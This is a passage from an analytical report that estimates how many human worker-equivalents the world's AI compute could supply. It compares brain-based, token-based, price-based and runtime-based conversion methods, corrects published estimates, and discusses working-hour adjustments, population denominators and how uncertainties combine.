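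Sharma started from electricity use instead. Data centres drew an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024. After subtracting cooling and other overheads, Sharma assumed that AI used 5% to 30% of the rest and that each joule powered 10¹² FLOP.

The table compares these counts with what they would have been if everyone had used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

| Hardware counted | Total FLOP/s | Published number of brains | Number at 10¹⁵ |
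|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers, 2007 (Hilbert and López) | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 64 | 6,400 |
| All computers, 2015 (AI Impacts) | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ | 200 to 1,500 | 200,000 to 1.5 million |
| All computers, 2023 (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 10²³ (implied) | 100 million at most | 100 million at most |
| AI computing in data centres, 2024 (Sharma) | 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² | 100,000 to 10 million | 1.8 million to 11 million |

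The published counts rise by a factor of more than a million between 2007 and 2023, but a factor of 100 comes from using a smaller figure for the brain. Converting counts from different years to the same brain figure cancels out the uncertainty about the brain, so the change reflects only the hardware, provided that both counts cover the same kinds of computer.

Chip speeds need the same check. Shiller, like Erdil and Besiroglu, gives the H100 an 8-bit speed of about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice the speed used to calculate H100-equivalents in earlier sections. Nvidia advertises the higher speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Using it without adjustment doubles the estimated number of brains.

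### The brain-based figure for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, and that they delivered around 10²⁵ FLOP per day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the conversion is:

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch AI rounds this figure of 116,000 to 100,000 workers and mistakenly describes it as about 500 times smaller than its own token-based estimate of 7 million. It is about 60 times smaller, or 70 times using the rounded figure.

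The real gap is smaller still, because the 116,000 brains run 24 hours a day while the 7 million workers each work eight. Each brain covers three eight-hour shifts, so OpenAI's chips could match about 350,000 full-time workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20. The two methods would agree if a brain needed about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is well within Carlsmith's plausible range, so the comparison does not show that either method is wrong.

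The number of brains depends heavily on utilisation. At their rated 8-bit speed, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would perform 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so Epoch AI's daily total implies a utilisation of about 12%, which gives 116,000 brains. The rule of one brain per H100 assumes 50% utilisation, which would give 480,000 brains. At 12%, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would match only 4.8 million brains.

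Epoch AI's 10²⁵ FLOP already allows for utilisation. Adjusting for it again would reduce 116,000 brains to about 14,000, the number a 500-fold gap requires. This may be how the error arose, although Epoch AI does not explain the figure.

OpenAI has added chips since that estimate. If about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving its users at the end of 2025, they could match around 210,000 brains at the same utilisation, or 630,000 people working eight-hour days.

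### Whether software will match the brain

The brain method's main advantage is that it requires no data about current models. To make a token-based estimate for 2035, a forecaster would have to guess how many tokens a model of that year will use for a day's work. The brain method requires only the hardware and one fixed number, but it relies on the strong assumption that software will get as much work out of each FLOP as the brain does.

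Software could easily need more computing power than Carlsmith's figure, which depends on having the right software, and that may be very hard to create. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could point to models that reproduced specific behaviours. With so few neurons, computing power was never the obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the first AI systems that can replace people to need substantially more computing power than a brain, and the costs to fall later. If so, a brain-based count would overstate the number of workers when such systems first appear. Each worker would also cost more, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, even a brain figure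 of 10¹⁶ instead of 10¹⁵ makes explosive growth unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

There are also reasons to expect software to do better than the brain. The brain evolved to fit inside a skull, run on 20 watts and control a body, and nothing suggests that it is the most efficient design for office work. Erdil and Besiroglu add that developers can copy the best system they have, while employers have to hire from people of widely varying ability. But Paul Christiano, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith consulted, expects that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Software could not do much better on those tasks.

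Current models seem to be more efficient than the brain at some tasks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assigned to one brain would produce 1,700 to 10,000 tokens per second, far more than anyone can read or write. For work that is mainly handling text, a conversion rate based on the brain therefore probably underestimates the number of workers.

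## Converting compute into people through tokens and measured tasks

Instead of asking what a brain computes, a forecaster can compare the text that models process with the work that people do:

AI worker-equivalents = tokens per day ÷ tokens per human workday

Epoch AI used this method in its October 2025 estimate of 7 million AI workers for OpenAI. The number of tokens per day is uncertain by a factor of about ten. The number per workday is harder to estimate, because a day's work has no natural length in tokens.

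### Tokens per day

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. OpenAI used about 44% of them for inference and the rest for training and experiments. The inference share comes to 480,000 H100-equivalents and 10²⁵ FLOP per day, the same as in the brain-based estimate.

The next step depends on the size of GPT-5, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Epoch AI's range of 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token rests on a guess that the model activates between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters. The two ends of the range give:

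10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 trillion tokens per day

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 100 trillion tokens per day

Epoch AI rounds this to between 10 and 100 trillion. As a check, it made a second estimate from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in mid-2024 and 2.6 billion a year later, so at the same growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September 2025. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message, which makes 16 trillion tokens per day. It then added a quarter for use of OpenAI's models through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model and is billed by the token, bringing the total to 20 trillion.

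Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. The message count supports this figure only if the assumed average of 4,000 tokens per message is right. At 1,000 tokens per message, the second method would give 5 trillion. Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 words, far longer than most replies users see, so the assumption makes sense only if it includes hidden reasoning or text the model reads. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, which suggests that 19 trillion is at least the right order of magnitude for OpenAI.

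### Tokens per human workday

Epoch AI used two conversion rates. The first is based on the speed of human thought, which Epoch puts at about 380 words per minute. People think more than they read, speak or write, so counting only written words would leave out most of their work. At three quarters of a word per token, 380 words per minute is about 507 tokens per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

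This rate assumes that one GPT-5 token does as much as one token of human thought. Epoch AI doubts that this holds in general. For example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would think in the time they need to translate it.

The second rate comes from tasks that people and models have both completed. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, pays skilled professionals to work on software tasks and records how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large version of this experiment. Its tasks include writing a script that converts data from one format to another, which takes a person 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, which takes eight hours. By 2026, METR's collection had grown to 228 tasks with about four human attempts at each, according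 to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would therefore use between 800,000 and 8 million tokens.

| Basis of the conversion rate | Tokens per workday | Workers at 19 trillion tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
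| Timed tasks, lowest token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Timed tasks, highest token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the two approaches and arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of 750. The median is close to the geometric midpoint of the timed-task results (√(2.4 × 24) ≈ 7.6 million), so the 7 million figure depends mostly on METR's software tasks.

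The result also depends on whether tokens that the model reads count as work. On RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks, agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000 in an average eight-hour run, according to a passage from the RE-Bench paper that caseymilkweed quotes. Suppose that one such run equals a human workday. If OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens are all output, they match 38 million workers. If they include input in the same proportion as RE-Bench, they match only about 640,000.

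### Converting through prices

Prices partly solve the problem of which tokens to count, since AI companies charge more for output than for input and more for large models than for small ones. Instead of counting tokens, a forecaster can estimate the cost of having an AI do an hour of human work, then work out how many chips that money would rent.

On RE-Bench, an eight-hour agent run cost about $123, while the same time from a human expert cost about $1,855, or 15 times as much. METR (2026) cites RE-Bench as an example of agents outperforming people on small budgets and falling behind on large ones, so the agent run probably produced less than eight hours of expert work. The saving also depends on the wage. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use, eight hours of human work would cost $1,149, about nine times as much as the agent run.

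Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than 10% of what it would have cost to pay a person for the same task. For a one-hour task, that means less than $14.36.

caseymilkweed's figure of 8 million workers comes from this study:

- About $80 of AI use, at API prices, seemed to match 13 hours of human work, so one hour of human work cost about $6.
- An hour on an H100 cost about $12 on Amazon's cloud service, so $6 paid for half an hour.
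- The world's 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could therefore do 8 million hours of human work every hour.

caseymilkweed then uses the result as the starting point for a forecast up to 2027.

The $12 price is much higher than what most customers pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis prefers contract prices to public listings because customers rent most chips for six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives more recent prices of $2.74 in an index of actual transactions in mid-October 2026 and $3.53 for the median advertised price.

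The table keeps caseymilkweed's $6 per human hour and 4 million chips but changes the rental price.

| Price of one H100-hour | Source of the price | H100-hours per human hour | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | caseymilkweed, implied | 0.5 | 8 million |
| $3.53 | EconoTimes, advertised, October 2026 | 1.7 | 2.4 million |
| $2.74 | EconoTimes, transactions, October 2026 | 2.2 | 1.8 million |
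| $2.35 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts, March 2026 | 2.6 | 1.6 million |
| $1.70 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts, October 2025 | 3.5 | 1.1 million |

Cheaper chips lower the estimated number of workers because the method infers chip time from money. If $6 rents more hours on a chip, then an hour of human work appears to need more chip hours, even though the chips have not become less productive.

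This exposes a weakness in the method, which assumes that the whole API price pays for chips, when some of it is profit. If half is profit, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, only $3 pays for computing. At $2.74 per H100-hour, the 4 million chips would then match about 3.7 million workers instead of 1.8 million. API prices and rental prices should also come from the same date. The $6 reflects the models and prices of early 2025 or before, so using 2026 rental prices shows how sensitive the result is but does not give an estimate for 2026.

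A second correction raises the estimate. The 8 million figure counts hours of human work done per hour. As in the brain-based count, chips running all day cover three eight-hour shifts, so they could match three times as many full-time workers. This raises the 1.8 million in the table to 5.5 million. The original 8 million is therefore less wrong than its chip price alone would make it, but only because the two errors partly cancel out.

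### How the cost changes with the length of the task

The price method uses the same cost for every hour of human work, but long tasks can cost much more per hour than short ones. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines this using a METR chart that compares a model's spending limit per task with the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI spends.

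Ord divided the budget by the time horizon to get a cost per human hour. The models' lowest costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose as tasks approached the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3's cost reached $350 on 90-minute tasks.

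The figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR estimated their costs from the prices of an older model, o1. Ord's method also tends to overstate costs, because the budget has to be large enough for the most expensive tasks a model completes, and most tasks use less.

Even so, on Ord's figures, the same spending on GPT-5 would match nine times as many people on 45-minute tasks as on two-hour tasks. A conversion rate measured on short tasks can therefore greatly overstate the number of workers available for long ones.

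### Counting agents by their running time

In March 2026, 01.me took a different approach for its estimate of 6.8 million AI workers. It did not measure how much human work an AI does. It defined a worker as an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week, about the speed of the leading agents at the time, and calculated how many of them the world's chips could run:

- The world had about 6 million chips equal to an Nvidia H200, of which 60%, or 3.6 million, ran inference.
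- A server with eight chips could write 3,000 tokens per second at most. To leave spare capacity for busy periods, 01.me counted only half of this.
- The remaining 1,500 tokens per second were enough for 15 agents, so 450,000 servers could run about 6.8 million.

The estimate excludes the compute for processing input because servers can reuse the cache for most of what an agent reads. An agent at this speed writes 2.9 million tokens in eight hours, which is within the range Epoch AI derived from timed tasks.

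The number of chips is the least convincing assumption. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI estimated that there were about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than three times the number assumed. With 20 million chips and no other changes, the method would give about 22 million workers.

01.me checked its result in two ways. It divided the $90 billion a year that AI companies were earning by the cost of one worker's tokens, which is $864 a month at $15 per million tokens. This gave 8.7 million workers, or between 5 and 9 million for the models it counted as good enough. It also divided the 10 gigawatts of electricity available for running language models by 650 watts per worker, which gave 15.4 million.

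The revenue check agrees with the hardware estimate less closely than it appears to. The revenue check is based on 160 hours of work per agent per month, but the hardware estimate counts agents running at once. If agents took turns on the chips around the clock, each working 40 of the week's 168 hours, the same hardware could support 4.2 times as many, or about 28 million. The figure of 6.8 million is right only if all the agents have to work at the same time, for example because the people they work with keep the same office hours.

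Three published estimates are now close together, at 7, 8 and 6.8 million, but this doesn't confirm them, because they cover different chips and use different working hours. The last column of the table puts them on the same basis.

| Estimate | Chips | Published number of workers | Workers per chip at any one moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 480,000, OpenAI's inference only | 7 million | 4.9 |
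| caseymilkweed | 4 million, whole world, end of 2024 | 8 million | 2.0 |
| 01.me | 3.6 million, the world's inference | 6.8 million | 1.9 |

Epoch AI's number per chip is about two and a half times as high as the other two, which is a small difference for estimates with such wide ranges. Its 7 million workers would run on about an eighth as many chips as the other estimates use, so its conversion rate would give far more than 7 million for the whole world.

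### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports how much the company's research staff used coding agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the hours people worked.

An agent-workday measures time, not output, so 3.1 agent-workdays do not equal the work of 3.1 people. An agent can do several hours of human work in one hour, or spend the hour on something useless. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents across a range of occupations and found that agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. If OpenAI's agents were always that productive, 3.1 agent-workdays would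 match about 26 days of human work, but the figure could be below 3.1 if much of their output was unusable.

OpenAI's report gives reasons to be cautious about the higher figure. In the six months it examined, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what agents did. OpenAI also expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest, because people and computing power remain bottlenecks.

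The spending figures are easier to use. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference per day at API prices, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of the median, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. With growth this fast, a figure for spending per researcher can be out of date within weeks.

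These numbers imply a minimum price for an hour of agent time. If a tenth of researchers each use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% each use at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940:

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

Dividing the spending by 3.1 agent-workdays gives at least $303 per agent-workday, or $38 per hour, if the spending and running-time figures cover the same people and days.

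*AgentTime* (2026), which tested whether agents can control how long they work, provides a separate check. It used about 1,700 hours of agent time and $86,000 of model access at list prices. About $13,000 of this went on additional runs that may not be included in the 1,700 hours, so an hour of agent time cost between $43 and $51. The same set of runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol, $9,000 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with OpenAI's Astra.

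The $6 that caseymilkweed calculated pays for work that would take a person an hour, while the $40 to $50 pays for an hour of the agent's time. An agent that works 8.5 times as fast as a person would do that work for about $6 at $50 an hour. The match with caseymilkweed's figure is partly luck, because the speed estimate comes from older models and different tasks. But a forecaster who confuses the two prices could easily be wrong by a factor of eight.

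### When more agents do not mean more work

Every estimate so far assumes that twice as many tokens do twice as much work. METR's 2026 study tested something close to this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, or about $2,400 of labor at $150 an hour.

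METR then gave agents the same problem, starting from a record of about 86 seconds, and measured their progress as spending increased. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR tested it again, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains.

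METR explains the pattern by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples faster than a person, but a second agent of the same kind finds few left. In such work, an agent may do as much work as a person for the first $3,000 but much less for the next $3,000. A forecaster who measures the conversion rate on the first $3,000 and multiplies it by all the world's chips will count far too many workers.

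Experiments on rented chips, rather than tokens, made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR believes its agents ran more experiments than they needed and that a better setup would reduce the cost considerably, though it doubts this would change the expenditure horizon much. For research that depends on experiments, a conversion rate based on tokens alone leaves out most of the computing power that each AI worker uses, so a stock of chips would support fewer such workers than their token use implies.

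This is only one problem, and it may be unusually hard for agents because people had already improved the record 78 times. Many ordinary jobs consist of separate tasks, and finishing some does not make the rest harder. In these jobs, doubling the number of agents may well double the work they do.

### Failed runs and supervision

Conversion rates from successful runs leave out two costs, the attempts that fail and the time people spend checking the results. Both are simple to include. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, each attempt by an AI uses A tokens and succeeds with probability p, and a person needs r hours to check each attempt. On average, the AI needs 1/p attempts to succeed once. That uses A/p tokens and saves T − r/p hours of human work, so:

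Tokens per hour of human work saved = A ÷ (pT − r)

If each attempt at a one-hour task uses 300,000 tokens, every attempt succeeds and nobody checks the results, replacing an hour of human work takes 300,000 tokens. If half of the attempts succeed and each takes six minutes to check, saving a net hour of human work takes 300,000 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1), or 750,000 tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers would then fall to 2.8 million. The formula assumes that failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, that checking always catches a failure, and that another attempt has the same chance of success. The last assumption is optimistic, because a model that fails a task once often can't do it at all.

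The time spent checking AI's work matters most on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave models several real problems from METR's own software and had the software's maintainers review the answers. A review took 3.5 minutes on average, and the easiest problems took the maintainers five minutes to fix themselves. On a five-minute problem, AI would have to succeed in more than 70% of its attempts to save them time.

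In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These averages cover all the tasks in the study, including those the agents did not complete. The agents' costs do not include checking by people, which the paper notes may still be needed.

### Which people and which tokens

The human side of the comparison is just as uncertain. On four of the problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. In one case, a maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor needed 81. AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's timed tasks also use people who are new to the problem, so an AI worker-equivalent in Epoch AI's estimate is closer to a skilled newcomer than to an experienced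 employee. If experienced employees are 5 to 18 times as fast on typical work, 7 million newcomers would do the work of only 400,000 to 1.4 million experienced employees. Four problems are too few to establish the ratio, and METR designed most of its timed tasks to require little background knowledge, which should make the gap smaller.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer program scores them automatically, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and none involves working with other people. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The average task had about three of these features, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length.

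Tokens from different models differ in value. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computing tasks, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash used 45.5 million tokens per task and cost about $10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 33.5 million and cost about $68. That is about $0.22 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $2.02 for Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks but cost about six times as much as Sol. Adding up tokens from all of these models would count a token from a cheap model's failed attempt the same as one from an expensive model's success.

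The same problem appears in 01.me's revenue check. The industry's revenue would pay for 310 million workers at the price of DeepSeek V3.2, but 5.2 million at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. 01.me rejected the larger number because it considered the cheaper model unable to do the work.

Token use per task has also grown well beyond the figures in Epoch AI's estimate. At Sol's 33.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for about 570,000 tasks a day. That would equal the work of about 570,000 people if each task replaced a full day of human work, or 5.7 million if each replaced two weeks. A forecaster who updates the number of tokens but not the tokens per workday will count too many workers.

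Some biases make the count too low. METR bases its human times only on successful attempts, and on long tasks often more than half of the human attempts fail. Including the time spent on those failures would raise the human hours that each completed task represents. METR's contractors are also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, who would take longer to do the same work. And METR runs its agents to find out what they can do, so a company trying to save money could probably get the same work from fewer tokens.

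## Dividing by population: a worked estimate

By Epoch AI's estimate, the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running Kimi K2.6. At the 6 billion for coding agents' typical prompts, a day's output is:

6 billion × 86,400 ≈ 518 trillion tokens per day

The next step needs a number of tokens per human workday. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives 800,000 to 8 million from timed software tasks, and 240,000 from the speed of human thought. At 8 million:

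518 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 65 million workers

The table repeats this calculation for each prompt length and conversion rate. For comparison, the last row gives the brain-based figure, which does not depend on prompt length.

| Conversion rate | 128,000-token prompts (500 million tokens/s) | 25,000-token prompts (6 billion tokens/s) | 8,000-token prompts (20 billion tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million tokens per workday | 5.4 million | 65 million | 216 million |
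| 800,000 tokens per workday | 54 million | 648 million | 2.2 billion |
| 240,000 tokens per workday | 180 million | 2.2 billion | 7.2 billion |
| One brain = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |

The token-based results range from about 5 million to about 7 billion, a factor of 1,300. Prompt length changes the answer most, by a factor of 40, followed by the conversion rate, by a factor of 33. The number of chips matters far less. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 instead of 20 million, which would raise the brain-based figure by only 7%.

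Some cells of the table are more plausible than others. The figure of 7.2 billion would require every request to be short and every token to do as much as a token of human thought. The two rates from timed tasks describe software work, so they fit best with coding agents' prompts. That narrows the range to 65–648 million. The lower figure is safer to carry forward, because newer models use far more tokens per task than GPT-5 did. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests watching whether future systems can keep to the low millions or low tens of millions of tokens per workday. At 20 million tokens per workday, the estimate of 65 million workers would fall to 26 million.

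The brain-based row counts brains that run 24 hours a day, and it includes all 20 million H100-equivalents, whereas the Blackwell racks amount to only 8.6 million. The racks alone could run 8.6 million brains, enough to cover the eight-hour shifts of about 26 million people.

All of these figures assume the chips are always running inference, but actual use is much lower. The estimate of worldwide traffic in an earlier section implies that people receive about 560 million output tokens per second. At 8 million tokens per workday, today's AI output would match that of about 6 million workers.

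The figures are also for the end of 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 large data centres had a combined capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, so the number of workers may have doubled by mid-2026.

### One model's tokens and another model's workday

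The table divides the output of Kimi K2.6 by the number of tokens that GPT-5 needs for a day's work. The two models have similar scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but they may use different numbers of tokens per task. If Kimi K2.6 needs three times as many as GPT-5, the estimate falls from 65 million workers to 22 million.

A forecaster who takes the number of agents from a cheap model and the quality of their work from an expensive one will overstate the workforce by as much as the two models differ. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many agents could run at the same time on the chips that manufacturers will have shipped between 2025 and 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million if they all use leading models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) puts the number at about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro,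 a cheaper open model, which is 11 to 58 times as many agents on the same hardware.

The rate of 240,000 has a different problem. Epoch AI did not measure it on any model, and it covers everything a person reads, thinks and writes in a day, while the capacity figures count only the tokens that the racks generate. Including input tokens would make the two more comparable, but with short prompts it would also multiply the result by nine, to 65 billion workers. That number is not credible, because a model processes its whole prompt for every request, and a person would not have to do most of that reading.

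The best remedy is to measure tokens per second and tokens per workday on the same model, and to count the same kind of token in both.

### Correcting for working hours

Chips can run for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees. Li and Bye apply this correction to their 33 million to 171 million agents and get 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

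Whether an estimate needs the correction depends on what it counts:

- A count of agents or brains running at one moment needs the full factor of 4.2.
- A count based on tokens per day divided by tokens per workday already includes a factor of three, because it divides 24 hours of output by eight hours of work. It needs only another 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4, because chips also run at weekends.
- A count based on tokens per week divided by tokens per working week needs no correction.

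The 65 million in the worked estimate came from tokens per day, so the correct adjustment is to multiply by 1.4, which gives 91 million full-time workers. Multiplying by 4.2 would count the three daily shifts twice and give 272 million. The correct adjustment raises Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI to about 10 million, rather than 29 million.

caseymilkweed makes the opposite mistake and leaves the correction out. With it, the 8 million AI workers become 34 million, and their ratio to the world's knowledge workers rises from 0.8% to 3.4%.

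OpenAI found that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is already eight hours long, so multiplying this figure by three because AI can work around the clock would count the same hours again. The investor Tunguz asks whether the figure is "just an AI working 24 hours a day while a human works eight". The total of about 25 agent-hours would fit that explanation, but Tunguz also reports that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, so each would have run for only about six hours.

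The full correction assumes that agents have useful work to do at night. If an agent must wait until morning for a person to answer a question, its chip may stand idle or serve someone in another time zone. The right factor is then between 1 and 4.2.

### Choosing the denominator

The table compares the 91 million workers with five populations.

| Population | Size | AI workers as a share | What it suits |
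|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8.2 billion | 1.1% | Output or AI use per person |
| Everyone in work | 3.5 billion | 2.6% | AI that can do any job |
| Knowledge workers | 1 billion | 9% | AI that can do most office work |
| Software engineers | 30 million | 300% | Conversion rates from software tasks |
| US full-time workers | 135 million | 67% | AI output used in the United States |

World population is the right divisor for questions about consumption, such as how much AI output each person could receive. It is a poor measure of how much labour AI adds, because it includes children and retired people. The figure of 8.2 billion is reliable enough for this purpose. For a rough check, Li and Bye give the US population as 342 million, and the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, gives the US share of world population as 4%. Dividing the first by the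 second gives about 8.5 billion, and rounding in the 4% explains the difference.

For questions about economic growth, the number of people in work is more useful, because dividing by it gives the percentage AI would add to the workforce. Including job seekers would raise the 3.5 billion slightly. Epoch AI describes the world's working population as two orders of magnitude larger than its estimate of 7 million AI workers. The actual ratio is about 500, so even if those AI workers were perfect substitutes for human workers, they would have added only 0.2% to the workforce.

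Knowledge workers are the natural comparison for AI that works on a computer, but their number is the least certain of the five. caseymilkweed gives no source for the figure of 1 billion. 01.me uses the same figure and puts these workers' combined pay at $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year. If labour receives 60% of world output, all workers together earn a little over $60 trillion, so 01.me's estimate would leave little or nothing for the other 2.5 billion people in work.

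The definition of a knowledge worker is also loose. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, and *Counting AGIs* puts the number of full-time US workers in 2024 at 135 million. The first figure is about three-quarters of the second, so the definition must include many jobs that current AI can do only in part.

The conversion rate comes from software tasks, so it fits software engineers best. At three AI workers per engineer, AI could supply more labour than human engineers on the tasks AI can do.

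A country's workforce is a fair denominator only if the numerator covers the same country. Li and Bye compare agents running on the whole world's new chips with the number of knowledge workers in the United States. The agents are equivalent to 140 million to 700 million employees, which is 1.4 to 7 for each US knowledge worker, or 0.14 to 0.7 for each of the world's 1 billion knowledge workers. Li and Bye give the US figures only to convey scale, but readers can easily mistake them for a forecast about American jobs.

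A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by looking at its own token use. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that Meta's 85,000 employees each used around 1 million output tokens per day, and that some Apple engineers may use up to about 5 million with Claude Opus 4.7. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday, that is between 0.1 and 1.3 AI workers per Meta employee, and at most 0.6 to 6 per Apple engineer. The company doesn't have to estimate the world's chips to calculate these ratios, and it knows exactly how many employees it has. The conversion from tokens to workdays is still uncertain, and here too the rate comes from a different model.

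### How the errors combine

Multiplying uncertain factors makes an estimate more uncertain, but by less than the worst case suggests. Suppose an estimate multiplies three independent factors, each with a 90% range from one-tenth of its central value to ten times that value. If all three are ten times too high, the result is 1,000 times too high. But each factor has only a 5% chance of being at least that much too high, so the chance that all three are is 1 in 8,000.

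To find the 90% range of the product, a forecaster takes the logarithm of each factor's error, squares it, adds the squares and takes the square root. The logarithm of 10 is 1, so:

10^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 10^1.73 ≈ 54

The product is uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

The same method works for the table of workers. Capacity varies by a factor of 40, or about 6.3-fold on either side of its midpoint, and the conversion rate varies by a factor of 33, or about 5.8-fold on either side. If we treat these as independent 90% ranges, the number of workers is uncertain by a factor of about 13 in either direction. The midpoint is about 200 million, so the range runs from 15 million to 2.5 billion. After the weekend correction, that is 2% to 350% of the world's knowledge workers.

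Small uncertainties add little to the total in this calculation. If the number of chips is also uncertain by a factor of 1.4 either way, the combined uncertainty rises only from 12.7-fold to 13.0-fold. A forecaster can narrow the range more by better estimating prompt lengths and conversion rates.

However, the assumption of independence is doubtful here, because long tasks tend to need both longer prompts and more tokens per hour of human work, and both reduce the estimated number of workers. If the two always moved together, their uncertainties would not cancel out, and the estimate could be off by a factor of about 37 in either direction, which gives the full range from 5.4 million to 7.2 billion.

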